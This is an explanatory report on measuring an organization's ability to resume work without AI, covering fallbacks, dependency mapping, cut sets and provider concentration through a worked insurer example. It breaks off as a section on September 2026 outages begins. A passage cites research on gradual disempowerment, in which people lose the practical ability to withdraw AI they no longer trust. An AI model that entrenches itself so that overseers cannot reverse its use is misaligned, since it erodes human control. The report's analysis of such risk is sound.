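# Measuring how quickly an organization could resume operations without AI

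## What it means to run an organization without AI, and why people want to measure it

Organizations increasingly rely on AI for work that their employees used to do, such as reading documents, answering customers, scoring loan applications and spotting fraud. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a November 2024 survey in which about three quarters of UK financial firms were already using AI. Any of these firms could lose its AI, whether for a few hours or permanently. A small set of proposed measures quantifies how long staff would need to take over the work, how much of it they could do, and how many of them still know how to do it.

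### The basic terms

A hypothetical insurer has 40 functions, 10 of them critical. A function is work the organization must get done, such as assessing a claim or collecting a premium, and a process is a sequence of steps for doing that work. The insurer normally assesses 2,000 claims a day.

An AI dependency is an AI component without which a function stops or falls below its normal standard. Suppose one AI model reads the photographs and repair bills submitted with each insurance claim and proposes a sum to pay, while another drafts the staff newsletter. The claims model is a dependency because the assessors would fall behind within hours without it. Losing the newsletter model would leave every function running as before, so it is not a dependency.

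The insurer has also set a minimum service level, the lowest output and quality at which claims assessment still counts as running. The level is 600 claims a day, or 30% of normal. The definition includes quality because approving 600 claims without reading them would help nobody. AI dependencies are judged against the normal standard, so a component whose loss cut output from 2,000 claims a day to 1,500 would be an AI dependency even though the insurer stayed far above its minimum.

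The insurer also could not operate at its minimum for long. If 2,000 claims arrive each day and staff assess 600, the queue grows by 1,400 a day. If the AI's return restores capacity to exactly 2,000 a day, the queue never shrinks.

Manual operation means people performing a function with tools that contain no AI. Ordinary software is allowed, so the assessors keep their claims database, spreadsheets and email. The line between AI and ordinary software can be hard to draw, as US insurance regulators found when their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), drafted a questionnaire on insurers' use of AI. The draft in NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) defines an AI system broadly enough to include almost any program that generates predictions or recommendations. Several commenters wanted to exclude generalized linear models, a long-established statistical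 method that insurers use to set prices. An insurer has to switch these models off in a test only if it counts them as AI. Either classification is defensible, but the insurer has to choose one before measuring anything and keep to it, or its figures from different years won't be comparable.

### What can take over from the AI

A fallback is whatever performs a function when its AI component is gone. For the claims model, it could be another AI model from a different supplier, ordinary software, or people with the policy wording and a calculator. The software could be a rules engine (a program that applies fixed, written conditions) that pays every windscreen claim under a certain sum and sets the rest aside.

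Only the rules engine and the people let the insurer operate without AI. Switching to another AI model keeps claims moving, which may be all the insurer wants at the time, but it leaves the insurer as reliant on AI as before, and possibly on the same infrastructure. The rules engine isn't manual operation, though, because no person performs the function. A realistic plan would probably combine the two, with the engine paying simple claims and people assessing the rest.

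Shelby makes much the same distinction. He calls an AI dependency "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable time and effort, "degradable" if the service could drop back to a manual process or a rules engine, and "irreducible" if there is no viable fallback. In his example, a firm replaces its rules engine for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. If the firm then scraps the old engine and keeps no other fallback, it has made the dependency irreducible, perhaps without anyone deciding to. A chatbot that answers customers is degradable as long as the firm keeps a contact centre big enough to absorb the calls. Cutting the contact centre to save money changes the classification even if the chatbot stays the same.

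This is why a written plan is poor evidence. "A fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control," Shelby writes, and he counts human oversight as a control only if the people are still in their jobs, can still do the work without the AI, and have kept in practice. Firms seem more confident than their testing warrants. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reported that enterprises say they are ready for failures of agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks themselves), but that few test recovery often.

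### Why an organization might have to do without AI

An outage is the familiar way to lose access to AI. On November 18, 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the web's traffic, took down ChatGPT, Claude and dozens of other services for over three hours, according to *AI Operational Resilience* (2026), an article from a vendor of risk-management templates. An outage comes without warning, but everyone expects the system to come back, and if it lasts only three hours, it may be sensible to let the work wait.

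Access can also end because a regulator forbids a use, a supplier drops a product, or a contract lapses. OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it was shutting down Sora, its video generator, and *AI Operational Resilience* gives April 26 as the last day of access through the app. Thirty-three days is generous notice compared with an outage, but waiting doesn't help because the service won't return.

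An organization may also decide to withdraw a system that still runs but that it no longer trusts. Shelby describes a credit-scoring model whose applicants gradually change as the firm moves into a new customer segment. The model scores every application on time and every availability monitor stays green, but the decisions get steadily worse. Nobody outside the organization forces the date of withdrawal, so managers have to switch off a system that appears to work and answer for the drop in service themselves. Our insurer would have extra work, since its assessors might have to reopen claims the distrusted model had already settled while also handling new ones. Another AI model may not help much if the managers' doubts extend to it.

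A missing fallback does the most damage in this last case, because it affects the decision itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organization may have the legal authority and physical means to stop an AI system and still find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. They argue that what matters is whether people can reverse delegation to AI in practice, whatever nominal right they keep to withdraw it. Their paper deals with civilization-scale catastrophes, and most of it is explicitly conceptual, but the point also holds for a claims department. An insurer that would need three months to get back to 600 claims a day will tolerate a lot of bad output before it shuts the system down.

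### Where the idea of measuring it comes from

The oldest tools come from business continuity planning, which prepares organizations for fires, floods and computer failures. A recovery time objective is a target for how quickly the people doing the repair should restore a function or system after a disruption. An impact tolerance is the longest or worst disruption of a service that the organization has declared it can accept, regardless of how the repair is going. UK financial regulators require firms to identify their important business services, set an impact tolerance for each, and show that they can stay within it under severe but plausible scenarios.

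Both concepts need some adjustment to fit AI. A recovery time objective typically covers the time until the broken system is back. If a supplier has permanently withdrawn the system, it is more useful to measure the time until people are doing the work at the minimum service level. An impact tolerance stated in hours of downtime is not breached when a model keeps answering promptly but wrongly. Shelby therefore wants firms to extend their tolerances to correctness and decide in advance how bad the output must get before they treat the model as failed.

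A second source of interest in measurement is the literature on long-run risks from AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human labor and thinking to function. As AI gradually replaces that labor, people could lose their influence over these systems without any sudden takeover. To address this, they write, "we need to be able to detect and quantify it". The metrics they suggest include AI's share of GDP, how many of the big decisions in companies AI mostly makes, how much money AI spends without supervision, how much popular content still comes from people, and how complex laws have become, as a rough sign of whether people can understand them.

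None of these would reveal whether a particular organization could run without AI. The two questions are related, since a firm that can't do its own work unaided has little room to renegotiate how much it hands over, but an insurer might drill its assessors every month and still let a model make every decision in between. The narrower question is easier to measure in one respect. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many large systems have no external reference point to measure against, whereas a claims department can be judged by whether its staff assess 600 claims today to the required standard.

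Calls for measurement have so far produced few numbers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in individuals' real use of chatbots, not in organizations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that gradual disempowerment needs a formal framework to define it, even for military systems alone. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) attempts a quantitative model, which assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year. It bases that rate partly on a finding of 10 to 15% skill loss per month under reliance on AI. Even 10% a month compounds to a loss of about 72% over a year, far outside the range of 3 to 15% a year that the paper uses to test its assumption. Skill and institutional capacity are different quantities, so the figures need not agree, but with inputs this far apart,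 a measured rate from even one real organization would be useful.

People who work on AI safety have also posed this as a practical test: could this institution get through 72 hours without AI, under stress, starting this week? At the minimum service level, the insurer would assess 1,800 claims in that time and leave 4,200 waiting. The question is appealing because a manager can't answer it by pointing to a policy document. But it is a crude measure. A pass doesn't distinguish an insurer that reached 600 claims a day within an hour from one that got there on the second evening by calling in people who have since retired. Nor does it show whether the insurer would be likely to pass again next year.

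### Four candidate measures, and who reports them

Four measures could supply that detail.

- Time to manual operation runs from the loss or withdrawal of AI until people sustain the minimum service level, which for claims assessment at the insurer means 600 a day, day after day.
- The share of processes with tested manual procedures is the proportion for which staff have successfully done the work without AI, from written instructions, within a set period.
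- Certified headcount is the number of people whom the organization has formally judged able to perform a given function without AI.
- The count of AI dependencies in critical paths covers the AI components in those chains of steps that must all work for an essential service to reach the customer.

As of December 2026, no regulator appears to collect any of the four as a measure of readiness to work without AI, and no organization appears to publish them, although some come close.

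The closest thing to a measure of time is a figure that financial firms in the European Union, including insurers, already report. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, these firms keep a register of their technology suppliers and the functions these support. The European Banking Authority (EBA) lists "Recovery time objective of the function" among the fields that firms fill in. But this figure is a target that the firm sets for itself, and it covers technology failures in general. A firm could also meet it by restoring the AI, without any employee doing the work by hand.

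American insurance regulators come closer to counting dependencies. In a draft questionnaire, they ask insurers how many AI models they use in each area of the business, including claims, and how many of those directly affect consumers, how many have a material financial impact, and how many were introduced in the past twelve months. A model in use is not necessarily a dependency, as the newsletter model shows, and ten models in claims might include only one that matters. A suggested extra question is how the insurer assesses the "reversibility" of its AI systems. The questionnaire's exhibits don't cover manual fallback.

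Twelve states were testing the questionnaire in 2026, and its sponsors aimed to adopt a final version at their fall meeting. The revised text, NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, adds an explicit request for an inventory of models, but none of the changes that the regulators list concerns operating without AI. The subject came up at an August 2026 meeting, though. According to the minutes (NAIC, 2026), Mary Block of Vermont compared planning for the shutdown of an AI system with planning for the disappearance of a key employee. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, said one thing to ask an insurer is how difficult it would be to replace or unwind a tool once an important workflow relies on it. AM Best has no official process for gathering such data.

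Researchers have gone further than regulators, on paper. *When Not to Automate* (2026) proposes scoring each role before a firm automates it, and one component of the score concerns recovery:

recovery score = 0.5 × b + 0.5 × (1 − min(h/48, 1))

Here b is 0.3 if a manual backup process exists and 0.7 if not, and h is the number of hours of downtime the firm can tolerate. Higher scores mean more fragile roles. With no backup and a tolerance of one hour, the score is about 0.84; with a backup and a tolerance of 48 hours, it is 0.15. The formula is simple to apply, but a backup lowers the score by only 0.2, and it does so even if nobody has tried it.

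Two other proposals focus on what people can do. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes that organizations using high-risk AI monitor and report their operators' capacity over time, instead of checking it once at certification. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, comes closest to directly measuring time to manual operation. For the two highest of its six levels of autonomy, it requires a periodic "unplug-the-agent drill", in which the operator withdraws the AI agent and measures whether the staff on duty can take over within the original time scale. According to the paper, the drill is needed because staff get worse at taking over when operations are uneventful, and the agent's own metrics don't show this decline.

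## Counting AI dependencies in critical paths

An organization has to know where it uses AI before it can switch the AI off and see whether people can take over, and it may have to find out quickly. In February 2026 the Pentagon was considering whether to declare Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, a supply chain risk. It contacted Lockheed Martin about an analysis of the contractor's reliance on Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Records of payments to Anthropic would not have shown every use of Claude. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, a law firm's advice to contractors, recommends also checking whether other companies' products, such as developer tools and copilots, contain Claude.

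### Drawing the map

The insurer maps one service at a time, and paying claims is the obvious place to start. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, treats a service as important if disrupting it could cause intolerable harm to clients or threaten the financial system. Firms had to finish mapping and testing these services by March 31, 2025, according to the FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026). A UK insurer should therefore already have a map that it can add its AI to.

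Staff then follow some real claims from arrival to payment and write down each step. Our insurer has four steps. At intake, a model reads the customer's form and opens a file. A second model screens the claim for fraud, and a third proposes a payment. Ordinary software then sends the money.

The AI in each step can be hard to find. Shelby tells firms to look for components they built themselves, components inside products they bought, and models they call from an outside provider. He warns that the resulting map is often incomplete, because a vendor can add AI to a product, or a delivery team can add it to a workflow, without anyone updating the register. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that a third of the AI uses in its survey were third-party implementations. According to a summary of the survey by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024), firms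 understood these models less completely than their own and expected embedded or "hidden" models to be among the fastest-growing risks.

Staff also use tools that the insurer didn't buy for them. Built In's *Your AI Vendor Could Disappear Tomorrow. Is Your Team Ready?* gives the example of an analyst who has built her entire research process around one model without any procurement decision. An assessor who pastes repair bills into a personal chatbot account would be in the same position. The insurer can only find out about such use by asking staff, who will probably answer more honestly if they don't expect to get into trouble.

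Finally, the insurer records which components can stand in for others. It has kept its old fraud rules up to date, and they can screen claims if the fraud model fails. The intake and assessment models have no such substitute. The insurer hopes people could do both jobs by hand, but nobody has tried, so it leaves manual work off the map for now.

### From a raw count to single points of failure

The insurer's raw count is three, one for each model. This count is easy to report, but it gives the fraud model, which has a substitute, the same weight as the assessment model, which doesn't.

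Safety engineers deal with this problem by working out a system's minimal cut sets. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) defines these as the minimal combinations of component failures that lead to a system failure. "Minimal" means that every failure in the combination is necessary. The insurer's path stops if any of these happens:

- the intake model fails;
- the fraud model and the fraud rules both fail;
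- the assessment model fails;
- the payment software fails.

Each line is a minimal cut set. Losing the intake and fraud models together would also stop the path, but that pair isn't minimal, because losing the intake model alone is enough. The path counts as stopped when the insurer can't pay its minimum of 600 claims a day.

A component that forms a cut set by itself is a single point of failure, because losing it stops the path. The insurer has three such components, and two of them are AI.

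Suppose the insurer has a backup assessment model from another supplier, ready to use. The assessment step then fails only if both models fail. Strictly speaking, the backup isn't an AI dependency, since losing it on an ordinary day would change nothing. The raw count should still include it because the insurer may have to rely on it.

| | Three models | With a backup assessment model |
|---|---|---|
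| AI components on the path | 3 | 4 |
| AI single points of failure | 2 | 1 |
| Steps that stop if all AI goes | 2 | 2 |

The purchase raised the raw count but made the path less fragile. Leaving aside the payment software, if each model and the fraud rules were down on 1% of days, independently, the path would stop on about 2% of days before the purchase and about 1% after. A target of fewer AI components would have discouraged the purchase.

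The last row of the table is the one relevant to running without AI. The backup doesn't change that number, since only people or ordinary software can reduce it. An insurer that reports its number of single points of failure should report this number alongside it, since a firm could have no single points of failure and still depend entirely on AI.

Two alternatives may also fail together. *Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (2022) examines the system that gives a nuclear reactor's operators their readings and alarms. The system has two divisions for safety, but the study found 43 software failures that could each cause the top-level failure alone, because similar designs put the same latent flaw in both divisions. The study deliberately excluded other systems that provide further redundancy, so the reactor itself isn't that fragile.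 The same risk applies to an insurer whose main and backup models are versions of the same underlying model or run on the same cloud. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020) handles such cases by counting the shared cause itself as a single point of failure.

That method ranks cut sets only by size, on the assumption that larger ones fail less often. This is a sensible way to start when failure rates are unknown, but it can mislead. If two models fail independently and each is down on 20% of days, both will be down on 4% of days, which is worse than relying on one model that is down on 1%.

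*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025) offers a graded alternative to counting. A sole provider gets a weight of 1, each of n perfect substitutes gets 1/n, and a provider with some advantage over the others gets something in between. If the fraud rules are treated as equal to the fraud model, the insurer's three models score 1, 0.5 and 1. The backup lowers the assessment model's weight to 0.5 but also has a weight of 0.5 itself, so the total stays at 2.5. The weights are useful for ranking components, but their sum does not show the improvement from adding the backup.

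### Shelby's matrix

Cut sets show which components have alternatives, but not how much the service matters or how much work a switch would take. Shelby's matrix is an attempt to cover both. One axis is criticality, which is how much the component contributes to an important service and how badly its failure would erode the service's impact tolerance. The other is substitutability, which uses his three classes of dependency (substitutable, degradable and irreducible). The combinations give four tiers.

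| Tier | Criticality | Class | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Get assurance from the provider, plan for exit, inform the board and try to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the component and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain and monitor it, in case more important services start to use it |
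| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

The insurer's intake and assessment models belong in Tier 1, and the fraud model in Tier 2. Buying the backup moves the assessment model to Tier 2 as well. This is the matrix's main weakness for planning to run without AI, because it puts a firm that can fall back on people in the same tier as one that can only fall back on more AI. An insurer can fix this by recording the class along with the tier.

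Shelby's summary also gives no tier for a dependency that is degradable but of low criticality, such as a model that sorts internal mail when clerks could easily do it. Tier 4 seems to fit best.

Shelby acknowledges that the matrix is qualitative and both axes are coarse. He suggests replacing the three classes with a score for the time and effort a substitution would take, so that the boundaries between tiers could be calibrated "rather than asserted". The matrix also takes the viewpoint of a single firm, which can't see that its competitors rely on the same model. His worked examples are stylised, and he reports no trial at a real firm, so it's unclear whether two people mapping the same insurer would agree on the tiers.

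### Where counting breaks down

The count depends on the unit chosen. The insurer's intake "model" might be three models, one that turns scans into text, one that identifies the type of claim and one that translates. If intake needs all of them, the original path has five AI components and four AI single points, though nothing about the business has changed. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses whole organizations as its unit, so three models from one supplier would be a single node. That suits the paper's focus on power and governance, as well as the question of how many components depend on one supplier, but it hides the steps inside the insurer.

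A workable rule is to count AI dependencies separately if they can fail or be withdrawn separately, and to apply this rule every year. The number of steps that stop without AI depends less on how dependencies are counted. It stays at two however finely the insurer divides its intake model, as long as the list of steps stays the same.

#### AI inside suppliers' products

The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 started in a part of the product that few customers would have thought to list as a dependency. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score each web request for how likely it is to come from a bot. A database change more than doubled the number of entries in a file that the model takes as input (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally held about 60 features, and the software that routes traffic had a limit of 200. When the file exceeded that limit, the software crashed and visitors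 got error pages.

A company that had bought website delivery and protection from Cloudflare had an AI single point of failure inside an ordinary-looking product. It couldn't have found the model by listing its own AI projects, or just by naming Cloudflare on its dependency map. According to 6clicks, a software vendor that summarized the FCA's review, UK firms mapped their internal technology but treated outside providers as "endpoints" instead of tracing what those providers depended on.

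Cloudflare reported in 2026 that when the file is bad, its system now keeps using the last good version or, if there isn't one, lets traffic through. A raw count of dependencies wouldn't change, because the model is still in the path, but a bad file of this kind should no longer stop it.

#### Models that fail without stopping

Sites on Cloudflare's older routing software stayed up, but the same file caused every request to them to get a bot score of zero. Sites with rules to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors.

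Shelby calls this kind of problem silent degradation, and his credit-scoring model, which drifts as its applicants change, is another case. Silent degradation can continue for weeks. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its coding assistant to three changes made since early March. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The third was an instruction to the model to keep its answers short. Anthropic's staff had trouble telling the first complaints from normal variation, and at first neither their own use of the product nor their evaluations reproduced the problems.

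The cut sets don't account for silent degradation, because they assume that a component either works or doesn't, and that someone notices when it doesn't. The insurer can fall back on its fraud rules if the fraud model crashes. But if the model starts passing fraudulent claims, nobody has a reason to switch to the rules, so the model is effectively a single point of failure. The backup assessment model doesn't help either while everyone trusts the main one. Counted this way, the insurer has three AI single points of failure, with or without the backup.

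One solution is to count each component twice, once for stopping and once for going wrong unnoticed, and to remove the second count only where a working check exists. Shelby suggests watching for changes in the data that reach the model and testing its outputs against cases with known answers. The insurer could add 20 old claims with agreed settlements to each day's work. Shelby concedes that monitoring is considerably harder when a firm uses a model through an outside provider's interface, since the firm can't see inside the model and the provider may change the version without notice.

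#### Agents that choose their own path

A map is also accurate only if the steps stay the same. If the insurer replaces its assessment model with an agent that decides, claim by claim, whether to consult a repair-cost model, a translator or a web search, there is no longer a single path to map, and the insurer has to reconstruct the paths from records. Leach (2026), in *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, therefore wants organizations to be able to trace which model, prompt, retrieval source and tool call produced each action.

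With such records, the insurer can calculate what share of claims needs each component. If 2% need the translator, losing it holds up only 40 of the day's 2,000 claims. If 80% need the repair-cost model, losing it leaves at most 400 that can go through, fewer than the minimum of 600. By this standard, any component that more than 70% of claims need is a single point of failure. The percentages describe last month's claims, and the agent may make different choices after an update, so the insurer would need to recalculate them regularly.

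### Finding the dependencies that nobody listed

People who run a system often don't know who depends on it. In early 2022, engineers at Google discovered that Google Pay's page of past purchases was fetching merchant details from an internal Google Maps database. The database's designers had never meant it to serve the public, and its owners didn't know that it did. *Hunting for Risky Dependencies* (Klein and Klein, 2024) describes how Google looks for such cases. Each request carries a tag that names the service where it began. Engineers collect records of the requests, keep only those that began with an outside user, list every system those requests reached, and compare that list with the systems that are supposed to be internal.

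The investigation found about 30 services relying on internal Maps systems, which is good evidence that even a technically strong company can be wrong about its critical paths. Klein and Klein add that a register can take years to cover all of a company's services, and that new dependencies may appear in the meantime. Tracing can also miss dependencies, because the tag can get lost when one system leaves a message in a queue for another.

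Google also has a common infrastructure for almost all its services, which the insurer lacks. The nearest equivalent for most firms is to log calls to AI models as they leave the network. A security specialist quoted by VentureBeat recommends doing this at the gateway, so that the firm can see current usage instead of relying on a list of vendors. The log would show a delivery team's forgotten model, but not a model that a supplier calls from its own servers or a chatbot on an assessor's phone.

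Switching systems off can expose some of the dependencies that logs miss. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test in which the company's engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to find hidden dependencies. Within minutes, users inside and outside the company had lost access to key systems. The engineers abandoned the test, found that their procedure for undoing it didn't work, and needed about an hour to restore access by other means. They had reviewed the test thoroughly and thought its scope was limited. An insurer running a similar test should therefore expect surprises, and it might begin with a copy of its systems, as the specialist in VentureBeat suggests for a "kill test" of a firm's most important AI vendor.

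A test can also miss dependencies on systems that it leaves running. Cloudflare had designed its control systems to survive the loss of any one of three data centers in Oregon. Its engineers had switched off the two smaller ones completely, both separately and together, but in the largest they had switched off only the part that belonged to the shared backup arrangement. When that whole building lost power in November 2023, supposedly protected services failed because they relied on two systems that ran only there (Prince, 2023, *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage*). An insurer that switches off its models one at a time could make the same mistake, because assessment might appear to manage without its own model while the intake model is still summarizing every file.

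There is some evidence that this work helps. The same building lost power again less than five months later, and Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman report in *Major data center power failure (again)* that the second failure was much less painful, which they credit to changes Cloudflare made in between. This is the company's own account, and the two incidents may have differed in other ways, but it fits with the law firm Covington's (2026) view that UK firms should run mapping, testing and the repair of weaknesses as one connected process.

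Real outages provide the same information without any planning. Krebs on Security (2025) quoted Nicole Scott of Replica Cyber calling the November 2025 failure "a free tabletop exercise, whether you meant to run one or not." She expected the use of unofficial tools to grow under time pressure, so the days after an outage are a good time to ask staff what they used.

### How complete are the inventories?

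The best evidence comes from the US government. Agencies have to list their uses of AI, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, checks the lists. The tax agency, the IRS, listed 126 active uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the list left out several AI tools that officials said the IRS had under contract to help build criminal cases. More than a quarter of the entries didn't explain how the use would benefit the agency. GAO recommended that the IRS identify all its contracts involving AI, which suggests that purchased AI is as easy to overlook in government as in finance.

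The IRS doesn't seem unusual. In December 2023, GAO reported that 15 of 20 agencies had incomplete or inaccurate data in their inventories, and two included uses that the agencies later decided weren't AI. MeriTalk reported that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, despite a legal requirement to do so.

These reviews show that omissions are common, but they don't give the share of AI that goes unlisted. They also cover lists of uses, which are simpler than maps of dependencies. Leach proposes that management report inventory coverage to the board, but a firm needs to know the true total to calculate coverage.

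The insurer could estimate that total with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose its register contains 12 AI components, a separate search of the logs finds 10, and 8 appear in both. The register includes 8 of the 10 components found in the logs, so it is probably about 80% complete, and the true total is about 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15. The two lists together contain 14, leaving roughly one to find. The estimate assumes that being missing from one list doesn't make a component more likely to be missing from the other. That assumption fails for AI inside suppliers' products, which tends to be missing from both, so the insurer should treat 15 as a minimum.

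## Measuring dependence on a few AI providers

Once the insurer has listed its AI dependencies, it can sort them by supplier. If its critical functions all rely on one company, they could all stop on the same morning. Provider concentration is the degree to which an organization's AI dependencies rest on few suppliers, and three measures express it:

- Largest-provider loss is the share of critical functions that would fall below their minimum service level if the most heavily used provider failed and no fallback took over.
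- The top-three share is the share of critical functions that rely on the three most heavily used providers.
- The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of all the providers' squared shares. Economists use it to measure how far a few companies dominate a market.

### Working out the figures

Suppose all 10 of the insurer's critical functions depend on AI, each through a single provider. Provider A supports six of them, B three and C one. Losing A would stop six functions, so the largest-provider loss is 60%. The top-three share is 100%, as it must be for a firm with only three providers, which makes this measure more useful for a whole industry than for one insurer. The index is:

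0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46

An index of 1 means that one provider supports everything, and n equal providers give an index of 1/n. The insurer's index of 0.46 is therefore equivalent to having about 2.2 equal providers (1 ÷ 0.46). The thresholds that competition authorities use for markets don't work well here. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 0.18 (1,800 on their scale), and even an insurer with five equal providers would exceed that.

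Spreading work across providers leaves the average loss unchanged but makes a total loss less likely. If each provider is down on 1% of days, independently, the insurer loses 1% of its service over the long run however it divides the work. With one provider, it loses all ten functions on 1% of days, while with three it loses some functions on about 3% of days and all ten on only one day in a million. The index reflects this difference because the variance of the share lost is p(1 − p) times the index, where p is the chance that a provider is down.

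The index can also improve while the insurer becomes more exposed. Suppose one of A's six functions starts to need a model from B as well. Losing B would now stop four functions instead of three. To keep the shares adding up to 100%, the insurer counts half of that function toward each provider. The shares become 55%, 35% and 10%, and the index falls to 0.435. Any report of the index should therefore also list how many functions each provider could stop.

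Counting only critical functions can also hide some exposure. Shelby describes a firm that uses one model provider for its customer assistant, several internal tools and the analysis of new customers' documents. Perhaps none of these uses is critical, but the firm would lose them all at once if the provider failed. The insurer can check for this by repeating the calculation across all 40 of its functions.

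### Models, clouds and hardware

Now suppose A and B run their models on the same cloud, and C uses a different one. At the cloud level the shares are 90% and 10%, so the largest-provider loss is 90% and the index is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The insurer still has contracts with three AI companies, and those contracts might not mention the cloud.

Infrastructure maintenance disrupted OpenAI's services twice in five days in July 2026. On July 19, cloud maintenance reduced capacity in one region, and OpenAI needed about an hour to restore service fully. On July 23, a network maintenance failure at an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the interface that businesses use to reach OpenAI's models. The provider's maintenance system had extended routine work to devices outside its intended scope, and then the provider's automatic defenses against traffic floods caused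 a second wave of errors. This disruption lasted more than six and a half hours, according to OpenAI (2026).

In both cases OpenAI's engineers moved traffic away from the affected region. A cloud-level index of 0.82 therefore overstates the danger from a regional fault if A and B run in different regions. It is a better guide to what would happen if the whole cloud company failed or stopped serving both.

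Dependence on hardware needs its own measure because the company running a model may not own the machines it runs on. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) describes a data center in Memphis where Anthropic, the maker of Claude, uses chips owned by SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of the data center's capacity. An insurer that used Claude and kept Grok as a backup would have two model providers, but both would depend partly on the same hardware owner.

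That owner can also take the hardware back. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that SpaceXAI's Elon Musk reserved the right to reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. According to SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison quoted, either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Losing the site wouldn't necessarily stop Claude, since Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

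Chip makers are another source of concentration. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 uses three types of chip, all from Nvidia. If the insurer's three providers all used Nvidia chips, the index for chip makers would be 1. But existing chips would keep working if Nvidia stopped deliveries, so there would probably be no outage the next day, though the providers would have difficulty expanding or replacing equipment over the following years.

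Averaging the layers into one score would hide which layer needs fixing. The insurer could lower its model-level index by moving some functions to a fourth AI company, but if that company used the same cloud as A and B, the cloud-level index would stay the same or rise.

### What the EU's supplier register records

Insurers in the EU already collect much of the information for these calculations in the supplier register that the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires. They use standard templates that the European Commission adopted in 2024. For critical or important functions, firms also list the subcontractors that underpin the service and rank them by their place in the supply chain, so a well-kept register would show that A and B share a cloud.

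The register also covers substitutability. For each provider that supports a critical or important function, the firm chooses one of four levels: not substitutable, highly complex to substitute, of medium complexity, or easily substitutable. If it chooses one of the two hardest levels, it gives the reason, such as a lack of real alternatives or the difficulty of migrating. It also records:

- whether it has an exit plan;
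- how hard it would be to bring the service back in-house;
- how badly ending the service would affect it;
- whether it has identified an alternative provider.

These are the firm's own judgments, and it can identify an alternative without trying it. Bringing a service in-house also doesn't necessarily mean doing the work manually, since the insurer might run an AI model on its own servers. The templates have no separate category for AI among their types of technology service, so a regulator can't simply filter the register for AI. An insurer could add one column to its own copy to mark AI services and another to record whether people could do the work.

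### Official data on concentration

Published data show substantial concentration, but no official source appears to publish any of the three measures for critical functions that depend on AI. In 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey of AI in UK financial services. It found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). This figure measures how much firms rely on outside providers, but not how many providers they rely on.

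The Bank of England's 2024 survey comes closer, finding that the top three providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. These are shares of reported providers, so they don't show how much critical work depends on each one. They also aren't enough to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If the rest of the cloud market is very fragmented, a top-three share of 73% gives an index of about 0.18 when the three are equal and about 0.53 when one company has nearly all of it.

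The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) has more recent figures from an international survey. Among industry respondents, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's, while the top three cloud companies served more than 80%. The model percentages add up to more than 100% because firms can use several providers, so squaring and summing them would not give a valid concentration index. At least 33% of respondents used both OpenAI and Google, since 76 + 57 − 100 = 33. Many firms therefore have a second provider, but the figures don't show whether it could take over the first one's work.

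International monitoring is less advanced. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from the major economies, published a report on monitoring AI. The report discussed indicators that authorities could use to measure provider concentration, but found that most were at an early stage and lacked comparable data and common definitions.

Both the UK and the EU can also supervise important suppliers directly. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. In July 2026, Shelby still described the designation of major AI and cloud companies as expected. EU financial supervisors had already used the firms' registers to name 19 critical technology providers in November 2025. The list included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft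 but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Designation depends on a supplier's importance to the whole sector, so an insurer may still depend heavily on a provider that isn't on the list.

### The outages of September 3, 2026

On the morning of Thursday, September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Individual outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that it was unusual for all three to go down at once. The account below is based on the companies' incident records and statements, with times in Pacific time.

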